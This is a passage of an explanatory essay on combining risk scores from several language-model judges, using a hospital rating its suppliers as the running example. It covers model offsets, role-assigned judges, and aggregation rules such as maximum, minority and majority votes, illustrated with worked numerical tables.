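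These figures overstate the similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Even when two such responses expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remains after this correction, since pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Nobody has measured how similar people's responses to the same requests would be.

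Similar writing is also weak evidence of similar risk scores. Two models could compare time to a river and still give different weight to a missing backup test. A more direct test is to subtract each model's offset from its scores and look at what remains. In the supplier study by Pinto and colleagues, about two thirds of the variance among the five models' scores for the same answer comes from differences in their mean levels. Lin's depression study and Sunkavalli's essay study also attributed more of the variance to the models' mean levels than to the interaction of model and case.

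Models therefore differ in more than their offsets, but the remaining differences may come from chance or misreading. A difference in perspective would appear as a pattern, such as one model repeatedly giving higher scores than the others to suppliers that hold data on many patients. Some models do differ consistently in what affects their scores. In the Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues, longer answers raised Gemini's ratings far more than GPT-5's, but the hospital would hardly want its panel to favor long answers. On demographic bias, all five models gave nearly perfect scores, so their ratings showed no real difference in perspective.

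Jiang and colleagues also found that models' ratings correlate less strongly with the average human rating when people disagree. They collected 25 human ratings for each response and compared them with the ratings of several kinds of models, including four used as judges. The weaker correlation is probably partly a statistical effect, because responses that divide people tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation to predict. Even so, a model's score is a less reliable guide to average human opinion on these responses, where the average also hides the most disagreement.

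### Assigned roles

The hospital could assign its models roles, such as security engineer, ward manager and data-protection lawyer, instead of hoping that they differ in useful ways. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on three imagined AI systems. A language model listed up to nine groups of people for each system, such as surgeons, nurses and patients for a diagnosis assistant. A risk-assessment tool, also built on a language model, then selected the risks from a standard catalogue that applied to each group.

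A risk counted as a conflict if it applied to at least one group but not to all of them. Conflicts made up 20 of 30 risks for a fraud-detection system, 14 of 25 for a self-driving car and 10 of 47 for the diagnosis assistant. These rates are hard to interpret because the method can produce conflicts without any difference in perspective. Yadav and colleagues reworded each description in six ways and counted a risk only if it appeared every time the tool returned any risks. Suppose the tool returns a certain risk for 90% of rewordings, independently and regardless of the group. The risk then appears in all six rewordings 53% of the time, so it would count as a conflict about half the time with two groups and more than 99% of the time with nine.

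The explanations are more useful than the conflict rates. The method produces a rule for each group, with reasons for and against treating something as a risk, and looks for pairs of groups that use the same fact in opposite ways. For example, one group may consider a decision safe because a person reviews it, while another considers it risky despite the review. Since both rules mention the review, the groups seem to differ in their standards rather than their information. But the groups are simulated by prompting a language model, and real surgeons and patients might disagree about something else.

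Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, use roles to judge separately whether a chatbot's answer poses a medical, ethical or legal risk. One model makes a first assessment, models in three professional roles check it, and another model makes the final decisions. Tamayo and colleagues criticise majority voting because it leaves disagreement between models unresolved.

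The best version of the system, which also looked up outside documents, got all three decisions right for 76 of 126 answers. Its F1 score of 0.800 was 0.037 higher than the baseline's, but its advantage in getting all three decisions right could be due to chance. Scores improved considerably between the first assessment and the role-based check, though some of the gain may come simply from checking the answer a second time.

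Medical risk and legal risk are different things, so it makes sense to score them separately. If an answer scored 1 for medical risk, 2 for ethical risk and 9 for legal risk, the average of 4 would hide a serious legal problem that none of the assessors disputed.

A role can also change a model's wording more than its conclusions. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of variety rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, though the most common idea became less dominant. A model given the role of a lawyer might fill its explanation with legal terms and still return the same score.

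The hospital can separate the effect of a role from the effect of a model by giving every role to every model:

| Role | Model A | Model C | Model E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Ward manager | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Data-protection lawyer | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

In this invented example, the models differ by 2 points in every row, which looks like an offset. The lawyer's score is 3 points above the engineer's in every column, so the role raises the concern. If the hospital had asked only model A as the lawyer, C as the engineer and E as the ward manager, the scores would have been 6, 5 and 6, and the lawyer's concern would hardly have shown. The full design needs nine ratings instead of three, and it still can't show whether a real lawyer would share the concern.

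### Ways to keep a warning visible

The simplest alternative to a bare average is to publish the spread next to it, but a standard deviation or a range isn't always enough. The scores 3, 3, 3, 8, 8 and 2, 2, 7, 7, 7 have the same mean, standard deviation and range, but at a cut-off of 7 a majority of the models would flag only the second set. With five models, the hospital can list all the scores. It should first correct for any model's known tendency to score high or low, because otherwise the models will appear to disagree about every supplier. It also has to decide in advance what a large spread means, or busy staff will look only at the average.

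Keeping one score per perspective preserves more information than an average does, and works best when the scores measure different things. The three psychiatrists' ratings for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so reporting both added little. More scores also create more chances for error. If a system gets each of three labels right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 61% of the time.

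The hospital could instead use the highest score, so that a single 8 triggers a review. This helps it catch a danger that only one model noticed, but the highest of several scores is biased upward. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score is on average 2.3 points too high. With nine models it is 3.0 points too high, so adding models increases the bias.

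A minority rule is less extreme and triggers a review when, say, two of five models score a supplier above the cut-off. Suppose five independent raters each wrongly flag 10% of safe suppliers and correctly flag 60% of risky ones. The chance that none of them flags a safe supplier is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so an any-rater rule flags 41% of safe suppliers. Out of 1,000 suppliers, of which 50 are risky, the rules would produce these results:

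| Rule | Safe suppliers flagged | Risky suppliers flagged | Total reviews | Risky suppliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater | 41% | 99% | 439 | 1 |
| At least two raters | 8.1% | 91% | 123 | 4 |
| Majority | 0.9% | 68% | 42 | 16 |

If missing a risky supplier would be very damaging, the two-rater rule may be worth its 81 extra reviews compared with a majority vote. The differences between the rules would be smaller for real models, whose errors are correlated. If all five raters always made the same mistakes, each rule would wrongly flag 10% of safe suppliers.

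The hospital can also send cases with low agreement to a person. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure for patients awaiting surgery. One model writes an anaesthetist's summary of the risks, others write summaries as specialists, and an adjudicating model scores how well the summaries agree. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of five parts. One part covers warnings that specialists consider critical and has a weight of 30%.

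If the anaesthetist's summary omits one critical warning, that part gets at most 0.4. Full marks on everything else could still bring the weighted average to 82, which counts as medium agreement. Clegg and colleagues therefore add a rule that caps the total at 69 after such an omission and sends the case to a person.

This procedure also has drawbacks. It could prompt an unnecessary review, because a summary might lose points for saying "low oxygen" without a figure even though an anaesthetist would know what to do. It can also miss a dangerous omission if both summaries leave out the same fact. The paper's example is earlier treatment with bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make high levels of oxygen dangerous to the lungs years later. The paper presents a worked example and doesn't measure how many omissions the procedure would catch. Reviewing only the cases that divide the panel is therefore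 risky, and Lin's and Kohli's studies also found errors that most or all models shared.

### The case for averaging anyway

The hospital has to make one decision about each supplier, so it needs a way to resolve differences among the five ratings. If it sends every disagreement to a person, it may have to review most of its suppliers, and the reviewer will bring a perspective too. Jafari and colleagues rightly call averaging a policy choice rather than a neutral calculation, but so is every other rule. Under a maximum rule, the highest rating determines the result, even if it is high only because of an uncorrected offset. An average gives each model equal and limited influence, which is easy to explain and makes it hard for one faulty model to dominate.

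An average can still be useful when it matches nobody's opinion. If three people think the hospital should audit the transcription company once a year and two think it should do so every month, quarterly audits may be a good compromise even though nobody proposed them. Averaging works worse when there is no middle option. An AI system either reminds users that it isn't a professional or it doesn't, so a mean boundaries score of 3 doesn't correspond to any instruction a developer could give it. Likewise, the hospital can't partly approve the subcontractor that handles its recordings. It must decide whether a confidentiality agreement is enough and then score every supplier by that standard.
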